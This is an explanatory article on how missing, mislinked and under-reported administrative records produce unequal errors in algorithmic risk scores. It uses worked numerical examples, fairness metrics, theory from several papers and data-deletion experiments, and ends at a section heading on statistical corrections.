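# How Incomplete and Unreliable Administrative Records Cause Unequal Error in Algorithmic Risk Assessment

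## What administrative records are and how they become risk scores

An administrative record is information that an organisation keeps in order to run a service, such as a benefit claim, a jail booking or a medical bill. Public agencies, hospitals and lenders build statistical models on these records because they already exist and cover many people, although they were not created to measure risk. The models produce risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to have a given outcome, often on a scale such as 1 to 10 or 1 to 20. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) lists uses in child welfare, welfare fraud detection, tax audits, homelessness services and health care. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 200 tools in use worldwide in criminal justice alone.

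The records describe some people better than others, so the scores are more accurate for those people. Missing information can raise or lower a score. If a woman's record omits a psychiatric admission, she looks safer than she is, and if it omits her steady job, she looks riskier. A wrong score can hurt or help her, depending on how an agency uses it. Some agencies give housing to people with high scores, and others investigate them, so the missing admission might keep her from getting a flat or spare her an investigation.

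### From a clinic visit to a decision

Dana Reyes is a fictional resident of a fictional US county whose data systems resemble those of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS, 2024) describes a data warehouse that has run since 2001 and lists 27 sources for it, from mental health clinics to the jail. Most sources send a file every week, and software loads it and gives each client a single identifying number.

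Dana's records begin at a counselling clinic that bills Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Her brother Luis has the same troubles, but he sleeps on friends' sofas and keeps away from clinics and shelters. Luis is an example of a missing record, meaning a person or event that the database does not contain at all. Harron, Dibben and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, distinguish this from the more familiar problem of a record that exists but is partly blank. Sometimes the agency can tell that it has too little information. Allegheny's child welfare screening tool gives no score when the county holds only details such as age and address for everyone in a referral. This applied to about 10 percent of incoming referrals as of April 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

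At the clinic, a clerk types Dana's name, date of birth, address and a diagnosis code. The clerk might enter the code for psychosis when the counsellor meant depression. The bill may still go through, and then nobody has much reason to check the entry.

The weekly file then reaches the county, where software checks whether this Dana Reyes is already in the warehouse. Matching is easier in the Scandinavian countries, Harron and colleagues explain, because each resident has one personal number for health care, tax, school and the courts. Elsewhere, software compares names, birth dates and addresses. Deterministic matching applies fixed rules about which fields must agree. Probabilistic matching adds to a weight for each field that agrees and subtracts for each that does not, with a shared birth date counting for more than a shared sex. Either method can produce a linkage error, by failing to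 join two records of the same person (a missed match) or by joining records of different people (a false match). Dana marries, becomes Dana Whitlock, and visits an emergency department that mistypes her birth date. She now has two ID numbers in the warehouse, with part of her history under each. Allegheny's software looks for such duplicates but does not catch them all, and Allegheny County DHS acknowledges that a score can leave out records under a second number. Missed matches usually make a history look shorter than it was, while a false match can add a stranger's history to Dana's.

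By the next year Dana has a job with private insurance. She spends nine days in a psychiatric ward, the hospital bills her insurer, and the county receives nothing. When the scoring software counts her hospital stays, it gets zero. This is under-reporting: an event happened but appears in the data as zero, with nothing to show that information is missing. Akpinar and colleagues write Z for the true value and X for the recorded one. If X is 0, nobody can tell from the data whether Z is 0 as well. A blank cell would at least warn the analyst. (A missing record turns into under-reporting as soon as software fills the absence with a zero.)

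Dana's file also lists her as unemployed and living in a shelter. Both entries were true two years ago but are now stale, meaning they no longer describe her. Stale entries can occur throughout a register. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (Schnell and Weiand, 2026) cites an official evaluation of Germany's register of foreign nationals, which found out-of-date addresses throughout.

The model now turns these inputs into a number, using weights that analysts fitted to data on past clients. The analysts needed an outcome to predict, but no database records whether a client had a crisis, so they used a psychiatric admission paid for by Medicaid within twelve months. A recorded event used this way is a proxy outcome, and it is unreliable to the extent that it differs from the outcome that matters, as arrest can differ from offending. Past clients who went through a crisis at home,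 or in a ward that a private insurer paid for, were recorded in the training data as having stayed well.

Dana scores 4 out of 10, and the county acts on scores of 7 and above. She might have scored 7 if her hospital stay had been on file. If the score helps decide who gets supportive housing, as Allegheny County DHS's 1-to-10 housing score does, she waits. If it guides a child welfare hotline, the screener sees little cause for concern.

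An odd score does not always come from a bad record. Designers make many defensible choices about data, categories and methods, and different choices can give the same person different scores. Greene and colleagues cite a 2018 Iowa case in which one tool rated a man at high risk of sexual re-offence and another rated him at average risk.

### Inputs and outcomes, training and scoring

Four of Dana's five problems affect the inputs, the facts that go into the model. The proxy affects the outcome, though missing records and linkage errors can spoil outcome data too. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call errors in the inputs feature bias and errors in the recorded outcome label bias. They regard label bias as "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". It makes the model learn to predict the wrong thing, and testing the model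 against the same faulty outcome will not reveal the mistake.

They are less concerned about the inputs. If the outcome is accurate, they argue, analysts can add group membership to the model or fit a separate model for each group, and the weights will adjust to how informative each input is for that group. This seems right about averages but too optimistic about individuals. A separate model for the privately insured might give little weight to a zero, but it still could not distinguish Dana from a neighbour who has never been to a hospital, because both have the same zero. The county also often has no field showing who is privately insured.

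Akpinar and colleagues point out that under-reporting causes error both when analysts fit the weights to past records and when the software applies those weights to the incomplete record of the person being scored. Correcting only the training data or only Dana's file therefore leaves the other source of error in place.

The data used to build a model and the data it later scores can also differ without either being wrong. In Allegheny, the categories for behavioural health diagnoses changed, so some inputs became much more or less common than in the data used to set the model's weights. The analysts had also worked from finished records, whereas a hotline screener needs a score while staff are still entering information. A whole training dataset can be out of date or describe different people from those being scored. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention an Ohio risk tool that was developed using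 data on 452 defendants from that state and later used by jurisdictions across the country.

### Why some people leave fuller records

In a US county, whether a person's health care appears in administrative records depends largely on who pays for it. Allegheny's list of sources covers "publicly funded" treatment for mental health and substance use, and physical health care only for people insured through Medicaid. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Publicly Funded Behavioral Health Services* (2025), most of the behavioural health money comes through Medicaid, with some county funding for people who have little or no insurance. The warehouse is therefore more likely to hold records of depression in a poor resident than in a privately insured office manager. Akpinar and colleagues describe the same pattern in US government data generally, with agencies routinely holding health care records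 for people on public insurance but lacking them for the privately insured.

Newcomers also have thin records because another county holds their history. Allegheny receives birth records only for mothers who lived there at the time of delivery, and school records only from partner districts. People who avoid services out of fear, pride or bad experience may have no records at all. Schnell and Weiand cite estimates of 180,000 to 520,000 unregistered migrants in Germany, none of whom would appear in any of the registers planned for its 2031 census. Some gaps are deliberate. Pennsylvania's rules require an unfounded report of child maltreatment to be removed from the case system after a year and 120 days, and the screening tool can no longer use it after that.

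Which group is badly recorded depends on the database. Poorer people have fuller files in some databases, but the pattern can reverse in hospital data because patients with little access to care have fewer diagnostic tests on record, as Akpinar and colleagues also note.

Much the same holds for linkage errors. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* tested the matching rules for English hospital data on children's intensive care records. The rules missed 4.1% of true matches and made false matches at a rate of 0.2%, with ethnic minority patients more affected. In south London, *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage* found that mental health patients from every other ethnic group it examined were less likely to match than white patients. But of the 14 studies in the older review *Data Linkage* that compared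 ethnic or racial groups, only seven found lower linkage rates for minorities, and five found no difference. One Australian study found that mothers born in Australia matched less often than other mothers, because more of them gave birth in private hospitals whose data lacked their full names. So linkage does seem to be worse for minority patients more often than not, though the cause may be record-keeping at the places that treat them.

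Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*. They compared a matching algorithm's results with reviewers' manual judgments of 62,000 record pairs from four Indiana databases. The algorithm found 70% to 97% of true matches, depending on the age group and database. Much of that variation was between databases, and accuracy varied most among pairs with missing or conflicting fields.

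A linkage error matters more when a person appears in few registers. Schnell and Weiand simulated the German census on a synthetic population of 80 million and found that, in some plausible scenarios, linkage would miss 500,000 to a million true matches per register. An adult who appears in five registers can still be found after one missed match, but children appear in only one of the registers under consideration, the one for family benefits, so a missed match there removes the only evidence of them.

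### Three ways for information to go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the missingness depends on. Data are "missing completely at random" when the missingness depends on nothing about the people concerned, as when a server fault wipes one file in fifty. The confusingly named "missing at random" means that the missingness depends only on information in the dataset. For example, if one clinic never asks about employment, and the data show which clinic each person used, an analyst can take the clinic into account. Data are "missing not at random" when the missingness depends on information outside the dataset, such as the missing value itself. For example, heavy drinkers may skip a question about drinking.

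How well missing values can be estimated, or imputed, depends on this distinction. Imputation can work well for data missing at random, because people with similar recorded traits provide a fairly good basis for the estimate. For data missing not at random, people with complete records provide a poor basis, and analysts can't tell from the dataset how poor. Akpinar and colleagues classify county service records as missing not at random, because how much data the county holds on a person depends on how much she relies on public services, which often correlates with demographic traits that modellers leave out. Analysts still often assume that data are missing at random. Barboi and colleagues did so for their matching algorithm and left data missing not at random to future work.

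### Measuring unequal error

Suppose a county scores two groups of 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group will have a mental health crisis within a year. One group uses public services and has full records. The other is privately insured, and many of its hospital stays are missing from the records and counted as zero.

| | Full records | Thin records |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome, flagged | 120 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
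| People without the outcome, flagged | 80 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 70% |
| Outcome among people not flagged | 10% | about 16% |

The selection rate is the share of a group whose scores are above the cut-off for action. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flagged as high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it did not flag. With the same model and the same errors, which group is worse off depends on what happens to flagged people. If they receive housing, the thin-records group is worse off, because the model misses 140 of its people in need, compared with 80 in the full-records group. If they are investigated, the full-records group is worse off, because it has 80 needless investigations, compared with 40 in the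 thin-records group.

Calibration measures how closely predicted risk matches the rate at which the outcome occurs, here within each group. If the model gave the unflagged people an average risk of 10%, that estimate was correct for the group with full records and too low for the other. Even well-calibrated scores can misjudge individuals, however. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. If black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank rejects every creditworthy applicant from a high-risk postcode. Sparse records can have a similar effect because they leave the model with little except group averages.

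AUC (area under the curve) measures how well scores rank people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. AUC depends on the order of the scores, not their level. If everyone in one group scored two points lower, the AUC within that group would stay the same, but fewer of its members would reach the cut-off.

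Error rates can also differ between groups when the records are flawless. If an outcome is more common in one group, more of that group's members have risks above the cut-off, including some who will never have the outcome, so the group's false positive rate will generally be higher. Corbett-Davies and Goel emphasize that a gap in error rates therefore does not prove a defect in the data.

Each of these comparisons requires data on who belongs to which group, and that data comes from the same sort of records. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, and that the way the labels go missing changes the reported disparity. In the data behind *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, 24.0% of records were missing gender and 14.5% were missing country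 of origin.

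## Mathematical models of how gaps in the inputs produce unequal error

### An example with 200 people

Suppose two groups of 100 people have the same true risk. In each group, 50 people had an episode of mental health treatment last year and 50 did not. Within a year, 30% of the people who had treatment and 10% of those who did not will have a crisis, so each group will have 20 crises. The groups differ only in their records. Medicaid paid for every episode in group A, so the county has all 50 on file. Private insurers paid for half of the episodes in group B, so the county has 25 on file and a zero for each of the other 25.

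An analyst pools the 200 records and fits a model with one input, whether the file shows an episode. The 75 people with a recorded episode still have a risk of 30%. The 125 people with a recorded zero include 100 who had no treatment and 25 whose treatment is missing from the file. On average, the 100 will have 10 crises and the 25 will have 7.5, for a total of 17.5 in 125, or 14%. The fitted difference in risk is therefore 16 percentage points instead of the true 20.

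Suppose the county flags everyone with a recorded episode. (The half-people in the table are averages.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| False negative rate | 5 of 20 (25%) | 12.5 of 20 (62.5%) |
| False positive rate | 35 of 80 (44%) | 17.5 of 80 (22%) |
| Score for a recorded zero | 14% | 14% |
| True risk of people with a recorded zero | 10% | 16.7% |

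A score of 14% is too high for the zeros in group A, none of whom had treatment, and too low for the zeros in group B, a third of whom did. Group A's records contain no errors, yet half of its members get a wrong score because they share a model with group B.

Letting the model use group membership, as Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest, corrects each group's average score, because people with a zero now score 10% in group A and 16.7% in group B. But any cut-off between 17% and 30% flags the same 75 people as before, and the county still misses 62.5% of the crises in group B. The scores are also worse at separating people who go on to have a crisis from people who do not in group B, where the two average 22% and 20%, than in group A, where they average 25% and 19%.

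A recent theorem helps to explain this pattern. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. They define miscalibration as the difference in true risk between members of two groups who have the same score, and imbalance as the difference in average score between members of two groups who have the same outcome. After suitable weighting,

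miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share

where the last term is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Groups A and B have equal numbers of crises, so the right-hand side is zero and the two terms on the left must cancel. In the pooled model they come to −0.01 and +0.01. People in group A score higher than people in group B with the same outcome, and have a lower true risk than people in group B with the same score.

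Both terms are zero once the model uses group membership. The imbalance is zero only because two errors offset each other. Compared with group A's scores, group B's are too low for people who will have a crisis and too high for people who will not. Elzayn and Goldin note that such offsets can occur and that their mathematical identity does not make the offsets ethically acceptable. An auditor who looked only at the net figures would miss the problem in group B.

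If the file records steady jobs instead of treatment episodes, a steady job lowers the risk from 30% to 10%, and half of the jobs in group B are missing, then everyone without a recorded job gets a score of 26%. If the county flags all of them, it flags 50 people in group A and 75 in group B. The false positive rate is 44% in group A and 72% in group B, and the false negative rate is 25% in group A and 12.5% in group B. The missing job records therefore lead to more needless investigations in group B if the county investigates the people it flags, and to more help for group B if it houses them.

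### The general model of under-reporting

Akpinar and colleagues put the first version of this example into general form. Each person has a true input Z, and the database holds

X = Z × ξ

where the reporting indicator ξ (the Greek letter xi) is 1 if the value reaches the database and 0 if it does not. The probability that ξ is 1 differs by group. Analysts cannot observe ξ, and they fit one model to everybody without using group membership. The true outcome is a linear function of the true inputs, with no random error.

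With a single input that has the same true distribution in both groups, their derivation gives the fitted weight as a fraction of the true one:

fitted weight ÷ true weight = Var(Z) ÷ (E[Z²] − m × E[Z]²)

Here Var(Z) is the variance of the true input, E means an average, and m is the share of all values that reach the database. If m is 1, the denominator equals the variance and the fraction is 1. As m falls, the denominator grows and the weight shrinks towards zero, an effect called attenuation. In the treatment example, the variance is 0.25, both E[Z] and E[Z²] are 0.5, and m is 0.75 because 75 of the 100 episodes in the two groups are on file. The fraction is 0.25 ÷ 0.3125, or 0.8, which reduces 20 points to 16.

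The formula uses only the overall share m, so the weight would shrink just as much if the 25 missing episodes were spread evenly over both groups. The error becomes unequal when the software applies the shrunken weight to individual files, because more of group B's files contain a false zero.

Real models have many inputs, and some are correlated with the one that has gaps. Suppose the county also has complete records of shelter stays. Three quarters of the people with a treatment episode have stayed in a shelter, as have a quarter of those without one. Suppose too that a shelter stay adds no information about risk once treatment is known, so its weight would be zero if the treatment records were complete. With the gaps in group B, the formulas of Akpinar and colleagues give a recorded episode a weight of 14.1 points and a shelter stay a weight of 4.7, because the shelter stay partly substitutes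 for the missing episodes.

This substitution helps some people in group B slightly. Someone with an unrecorded treatment episode and a shelter stay has a true risk of 30% but scores 17%, compared with 12% for someone with neither on file. The substitution also affects group A, where a person with a shelter stay and no treatment scores 17% despite a true risk of 10%. More weight shifts to shelter stays as more treatment values go missing.

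Missing records for one input can also lower the fitted weight on a correlated input. Akpinar and colleagues give the example of visits to paediatricians and to internists, who treat adults. Many visits of either kind suggest poor health, but few patients see both kinds of doctor, so the two counts are negatively correlated. If paediatric visits go unrecorded, the weight on visits to internists drops, even though those visits are fully recorded.

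### When the group with worse records is selected too little or too much

Agencies usually have a fixed number of places or investigations, so Akpinar and colleagues hold the overall selection rate constant. They define a group's excess selection rate as its selection rate under the model built on recorded inputs minus its rate under a model built on the true inputs. Suppose the county in the treatment example can act on 75 people. With complete records, 100 people would tie at the top score, and a lottery would pick 37.5 from each group on average. With the actual records, the county picks 50 from group A and 25 from group B. The excess selection rate is +12.5 percentage points for group A and −12.5 for group B.

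To find the general direction of the excess, they assume that the true inputs follow a joint normal distribution and that only one input has gaps. The scores of people whose value is on file then form one bell curve, and the scores of people with a false zero form another. The group with worse records has more of its members in the false-zero curve. When the cut-off is high enough, the wider of two bell curves always has a larger share of its area above it. At high cut-offs, the group with worse records is therefore selected too rarely if the false-zero curve is the narrower one, and too often if it is the wider one.

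Removing an input usually narrows the curve, because less information remains to spread people out. If all the true weights are positive and no correlation between the inputs is negative, the group with worse records is always under-selected at high cut-offs. The curve can widen only when the missing input tends to offset the others. Suppose two inputs each have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and the same weight, and a quarter of the first input's values are missing. Under the formula, the curve then widens only if the correlation between the inputs is below about −0.55. Akpinar and colleagues think such patterns are uncommon in practice, and they mostly found under-selection in their experiments.

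But a cut-off counts as "high" only if it is above a turning point, and below that point the result reverses. In a model with one input, the turning point is the score for a recorded zero. That score was 14% in the treatment example, which is below the county's cut-off. In the job example it was 26%, which is above the cut-off, so group B was flagged too often. With several inputs, a gap in a protective input raises the turning point, sometimes beyond any cut-off an agency would use. Akpinar and colleagues note that realistic cut-offs are well above the average score, but that is not enough to guarantee under-selection when the missing facts are protective. Their "usual case" is best read as applying to missing signs of trouble, such as hospital stays or convictions.

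### What the results assume

The result depends heavily on the assumption that both groups have the same true inputs. Akpinar and colleagues say that without it, the direction of the excess is often impossible to derive, and the variance of the predictions is probably only part of the explanation. Selection rates can also mislead when the true inputs differ. Suppose that 40 people in group A and 80 in group B had treatment, and that the records show all of the treated people in group A but only half of those in group B. The county flags 40 people in each group, which looks even-handed, but it misses 33% of the crises in group A and 54% in group B.

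The formulas also assume that, apart from group differences in reporting, a value's chance of going missing does not depend on its size. If the most serious histories go missing, a weight can change sign. Suppose each day in hospital adds one point of risk. Half of a population spent one recorded day there, and the other half spent ten unrecorded days in private hospitals. The people with a recorded day have nine points less risk than the people with a recorded zero, so the fitted model treats a day in hospital as protective. This is an extreme case, but Akpinar and colleagues classify county records as missing not at random, whereas most of their theorems assume something close to missing completely at random. The theorems are therefore more useful for explaining how the error arises than for predicting its size in a particular county.

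The models also simplify by assuming that inputs and outcome have a straight-line relationship, that the recorded outcome is correct, and that values go missing at the same rates in the training data as in the files the software later scores. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) drop the last assumption in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. They worked with a regional health care provider whose records showed a COVID-19 vaccination for 40.5% of 121,329 adults, while federal data put the region's true rate between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many patients had presumably been vaccinated at pharmacies or stadiums that did not report to the hospital. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in patients' health.

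Zhou and colleagues give an example of how badly a model can fail after such a change. Two fields hold the same fact, and in the training data the first is almost always blank and the second almost always filled in, so the model puts nearly all its weight on the second. If a new office fills in the first field and leaves the second blank, the model does no better than giving everyone the average score. A model can do even worse than that when two inputs offset each other and one of them disappears. In one version of the example, with weights of 10 and 1, the squared error is about 50 times what it would be if everyone got the average score.

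Much of the damage occurs because the database does not mark missing values. Zhou and colleagues prove that if it did, and if the gaps were random or depended only on fully recorded inputs, the best predictor would be the same for every office. Without such marks, analysts generally cannot work out how much is missing. In the treatment example, group B's records would look the same if only 25 people had ever had treatment and the other 75 had a true risk of 16.7%.

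### Random noise and statistical discrimination

Under-reporting always replaces a value with zero. Most older theory instead concerns random noise, such as typing errors, which makes some recorded values too high and others too low but leaves them correct on average. Noise also shrinks the fitted weights, and it can produce unequal error even when it affects everyone equally.

Khani and Liang (2019) show in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that the same amount of noise in everyone's recorded values can produce unequal error between groups. In their example, two groups have true values averaging 1 and 4, the lower group is twice as large, and the outcome equals the true value. The noise reduces the fitted slope from 1 to 8/11, which pulls predictions towards the overall average of 2. The higher group's average prediction is 3.45, or 0.55 too low, and the lower group's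 is 1.27, or 0.27 too high. In general, the gap in average error grows with the noise and with the difference between the group averages. The gap in squared error depends on the groups' variances, sizes and averages.

False zeros have the same effect. Suppose 20 people in group A and 60 in group B had treatment, and half of the episodes in each group are missing from the records. The pooled model assigns a risk of 15% to people with a recorded zero, but their true risk is 12% in group A and 19% in group B. The model therefore underestimates risk for the group with more need, even though both groups' records are equally incomplete.

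Khani and Liang also examined models that use group membership. Such a model gives each group its own baseline, so each group's average error disappears, but two people with the same true history get different predictions if they belong to different groups. The noisier the inputs, the more the model relies on group membership. If the groups later become alike, the model keeps applying the old baselines, while a model that doesn't use group membership immediately stops producing a gap.

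In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps described an employer who judges applicants by an imperfect indicator of skill, such as a test. Because the test is noisy, the employer moves each result part of the way towards the average for the applicant's group, and further if that group's results are less reliable. In 1977 Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain pointed out that this adjustment does not lower a group's average pay if the employer hires everyone and pays them their expected productivity, although strong candidates from the noisier group are underpaid and weak ones overpaid. Unequal noise leads to unequal selection only if the employer uses a cut-off to decide whom to hire.

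The direction of the disparity depends on whether the decision-maker allows for the noise. Suppose two groups have the same true need, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a county helps people at 60 or above. With perfect measurement, it would help 16% of each group. Suppose true differences account for 80% of the variance in one group's measurements and 40% in the other's. A county that adjusts each measurement for its reliability, as Phelps's employer does, helps 13% of the well-measured group and 6% of the noisy group. A county that uses the raw measurements helps 19% and 26%, because noise spreads out the measurements and puts more people above 60.

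Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, prove a general version of the second result. A selector who ignores group membership over-represents the group with noisier measurements when picking fewer than half of the candidates, and under-represents it when picking more than half. In their model, requiring equal selection rates improves the average quality of the people selected. They restrict this claim to measurements that are correct on average, which excludes under-reporting.

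Random errors and false zeros can have opposite effects on a group-blind score. Random errors spread a group's scores and push more of its members above a high cut-off, while false zeros in a risk indicator usually bunch the scores at the low end. An agency that knows only that a group has "poor data" cannot tell which way the group's scores are wrong.

*Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) separates how favourably employers view a group from how informative the group's signals are. It gives conditions under which, if two groups have the same true skills, the one with the more favourable image and more informative signals earns more on average. Under-reported need resembles a disadvantage in both respects, since the records make a group look less needy and also reveal less about which of its members need help.

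*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) considers applicants who can shape the evidence about themselves. Groups with noisier signals have lower approval rates, as in the older models. But their members behave less strategically, so a decision-maker with a single application slot would rather invite someone from the noisier group. The paper concludes that a disparity at one stage need not be evidence of discrimination or reflect the whole process. The model is probably more relevant to job or loan applications than to jail bookings and medical bills, which people rarely shape to influence a score.

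### Bias, variance and noise

An agency that finds unequal error needs to know whether to gather more cases, collect more facts about each person or change the model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, address this by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictor based on the available inputs. Bias is the extra error that arises because the chosen type of model, averaged over many possible training sets, differs from that best predictor. Variance is the error that arises because a model fitted to one particular sample differs from that average. The difference in error between two groups is then

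(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance)

More rows of data reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and new inputs reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can equalise their expected error without more information or predictions that are less accurate than they could be for at least one group.

In the treatment example, the best possible squared error is 0.150 in group A and 0.157 in group B. The pooled model adds a bias of less than 0.001 in each group, which would vanish if the model used group membership. The example has no variance because it uses exact averages, not a sample. Nearly all of the difference between the groups is therefore noise, and adding more rows with the same gaps would not reduce it. Finding the 25 missing episodes would lower group B's error to 0.150.

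The size of the gap between the groups also depends heavily on how error is measured. The same scores that produce the small difference between 0.150 and 0.157 miss 25% of the crises in one group and 62.5% in the other. If the county predicted a crisis only where the risk was above 50%, it would predict none and be correct for 80% of the people in each group, so overall accuracy would show no difference between the groups. The split also works for false positive and false negative rates, which are more informative for an agency that acts on a cut-off.

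To judge whether more rows would help, Chen and colleagues fit the model to samples of increasing size and plot each group's error. They expect the curve to follow

error = a × n^(−b) + d

where n is the number of rows and a, b and d are constants estimated for each group. The first term shrinks as n grows, and d is the error that remains however many rows there are. If d differs between groups, extra rows will not close the gap. In that case they suggest looking for clusters of similar people in which the groups' errors differ most, and collecting new inputs that could tell those people apart. Their tests on critical-care data found that accuracy in predicting the deaths of cancer patients varied by as much as 20% between groups.

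*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when two groups share one linear model, sampling error in the shared weights raises both groups' expected error equally if their inputs have the same distribution, even if one group supplied far fewer rows. Sampling error affects the groups unequally when the distributions differ. Under-reporting creates such a difference in the recorded inputs, so sampling error may affect a group with many false zeros differently than its size alone would suggest. According to the paper, sampling error can also shift mistakes from one group to the other, so a small loss in overall accuracy can come with a larger change in how errors are divided between the groups.

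Analysts can estimate variance by refitting the model to resampled data, but noise and bias are defined by comparison with the best possible predictor, which nobody has. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) concludes that analysts often cannot estimate either one directly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, particularly with many inputs, and offer a partial solution. When analysts compare two models on the same data, the noise is identical and cancels out, so they can still estimate the difference in bias. This helps them choose a model, but it does not show whether a group's extra noise comes from missing records or from outcomes that are harder to predict. To find that out, the county would need another source of data, such as the private insurers' claims.

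## Experiments that delete data and test statistical repairs

The theory predicts the direction of the error in scores only under assumptions that real data rarely meet, such as that inputs are normally distributed and only one field has missing values. Researchers have therefore deleted entries from real datasets to see how the scores change, and have tested ways to correct the resulting errors. When signs of risk are missing from a group's records, the model usually selects people in that group less often. The common corrections are unreliable, and some reverse the error.

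### How a deletion experiment works

Akpinar and colleagues trained a model on a dataset they treated as complete. They then set some of one group's entries in one field to zero. For example, they zeroed the weekly working hours of 10% of the women and left the men's entries unchanged. They trained a second model on the damaged data and used it to score people whose records had the same kind of damage. The difference between the group's selection rates under the two models is its excess selection rate. They repeated the procedure for each numeric field and each group, erasing from 0% to 90% of the entries in steps of 10 percentage points. None of the models used race as an input.

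This experiment used three public datasets. The first holds 2018 census survey responses from 195,665 people in California, with income as the outcome. The second holds records of 7,214 defendants that the news organisation ProPublica collected to examine COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The third covers 1,000 German loan applicants.

Real outcomes are partly random, so a model can be wrong even when no data are missing. To rule out such errors, Akpinar and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the outcome from the inputs, then replaced the real outcomes with its predictions. A linear model with complete inputs predicts these outcomes exactly, so any change in selection must come from the erased entries.

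The researchers later put random noise back into the COMPAS outcomes, and erasing data had about the same effect as before. Even when no data was erased, the noise made the model select defendants who were not African-American less often than their outcomes warranted. This happened because predictions cluster more tightly around a group's average than outcomes do, and this group's average was lower.

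### Income, criminal history and credit

In the income data, the model selected the people with the highest predicted incomes. Erasing years of education or weekly hours lowered a group's selection rate, whether the group was women, men or a racial group, and the effect generally grew as more entries were erased. This fits the theory, because both fields raise predicted income and all the numeric fields are positively correlated.

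In the COMPAS data, the number of prior convictions mattered most. When Akpinar and colleagues erased it for defendants who were not African-American, the model selected fewer of them as high-risk. Because the overall selection rate was fixed, the model selected more African-American defendants, although their records had not changed. Akpinar and colleagues compare the erased convictions to offences that never lead to an arrest. If the police and courts catch one group less often for the same conduct, that group's records omit more of its offences, and the model selects more people from the other group as high-risk.

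Erasing ages had the opposite effect. Older defendants have lower predicted risk, so a defendant whose age becomes zero looks extremely young and therefore risky. As a result, the model over-selected the group with erased ages. This was the only case in which erasure narrowed a gap between groups. Akpinar and colleagues call this result somewhat artificial, since an analyst would notice a defendant aged zero. In the German credit data, erasing any of the fields made little difference.

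They conclude that under-reporting usually widens disparities in practice. But in the two datasets that showed clear effects, a higher number raises the score in nearly every field. The pattern may not hold when the missing facts are protective, such as a steady job.

### A county's birth records

Akpinar and colleagues also obtained private records of 39,365 births from a US county. This time they used the real outcomes and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within three years. The design imitates the model behind Hello Baby, an Allegheny County programme that offers voluntary support to families with newborns. The 51 inputs include child protective services history and the parents' use of publicly funded mental and behavioural health services.

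Researchers trained one model on the data as observed and another after setting the behavioural health fields to zero for the 72% of mothers who were not on Medicaid. At overall selection rates below 10%, the second model selected about 110 Medicaid families for every 100 that the first selected. Some of this increase fell on Black families, because Black mothers in the county were more often on Medicaid (the correlation between being Black and being on Medicaid was 0.44).

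This disadvantages families without Medicaid when a high score brings an offer of help, as in Hello Baby, but it would disadvantage Medicaid families if the same score prompted an investigation.

The "data as observed" already lacked records of much of the care that private insurers had paid for, so the experiment measures the effect of making an existing gap worse. Akpinar and colleagues suspect that the effect would be larger starting from complete records, which is plausible but can't be tested with this dataset.

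### Dropping fields, dropping rows and filling in zeros

An agency that distrusts a field can remove it. When Akpinar and colleagues removed the behavioural health fields from the county model, the disparity between Medicaid families and other families reversed. But whenever the county selected fewer than about 7% of all families, it selected Black families more often than it had with those fields included. Akpinar and colleagues do not explain why the two results differ. The model may have put more weight on other fields, such as child protective services history, that are more common in Black families' files.

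Removing a field also discards real differences. In the income data, women worked 35.4 hours a week on average and men 40.1. Without the field for hours worked, the model selected too many women and too few men, even though no entries were missing.

Another option is to delete every row with a zero in the suspect field and train on the remaining people, whose values are known to be right. This can recover the true weights if the relationship is linear and the field takes several values. With a yes-or-no field, everyone left has a "yes", so the model cannot estimate the field's weight. In the COMPAS data, this method recovered the true weights, but the disparity got worse.

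The treatment example from the theory shows how that can happen. A model with the true weights scores every recorded zero as if it were correct, so everyone with a recorded zero gets 10%, although the true risk for those in group B is 16.7%. The model trained on the damaged records gave them 14%, which was closer because that model had partly adjusted to the gaps.

Multiple imputation is the standard method for values that are visibly missing. The software estimates from complete rows how the field relates to the other inputs, draws a plausible value for each blank, and trains a model on the completed data. It does this several times and averages the predictions. Under-reported data have no blanks, so Akpinar and colleagues had the software replace every zero. Many of the COMPAS defendants really had no prior convictions, and the software assigned convictions to them. The error then reversed,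 and the model selected the group with erased convictions too often. The method would fail completely in the treatment example, because everyone with a non-zero entry has exactly one episode. The software would therefore assign an episode to all 125 people with a zero, including the 100 who never had treatment.

### A corrected loss and group-specific fill-in values

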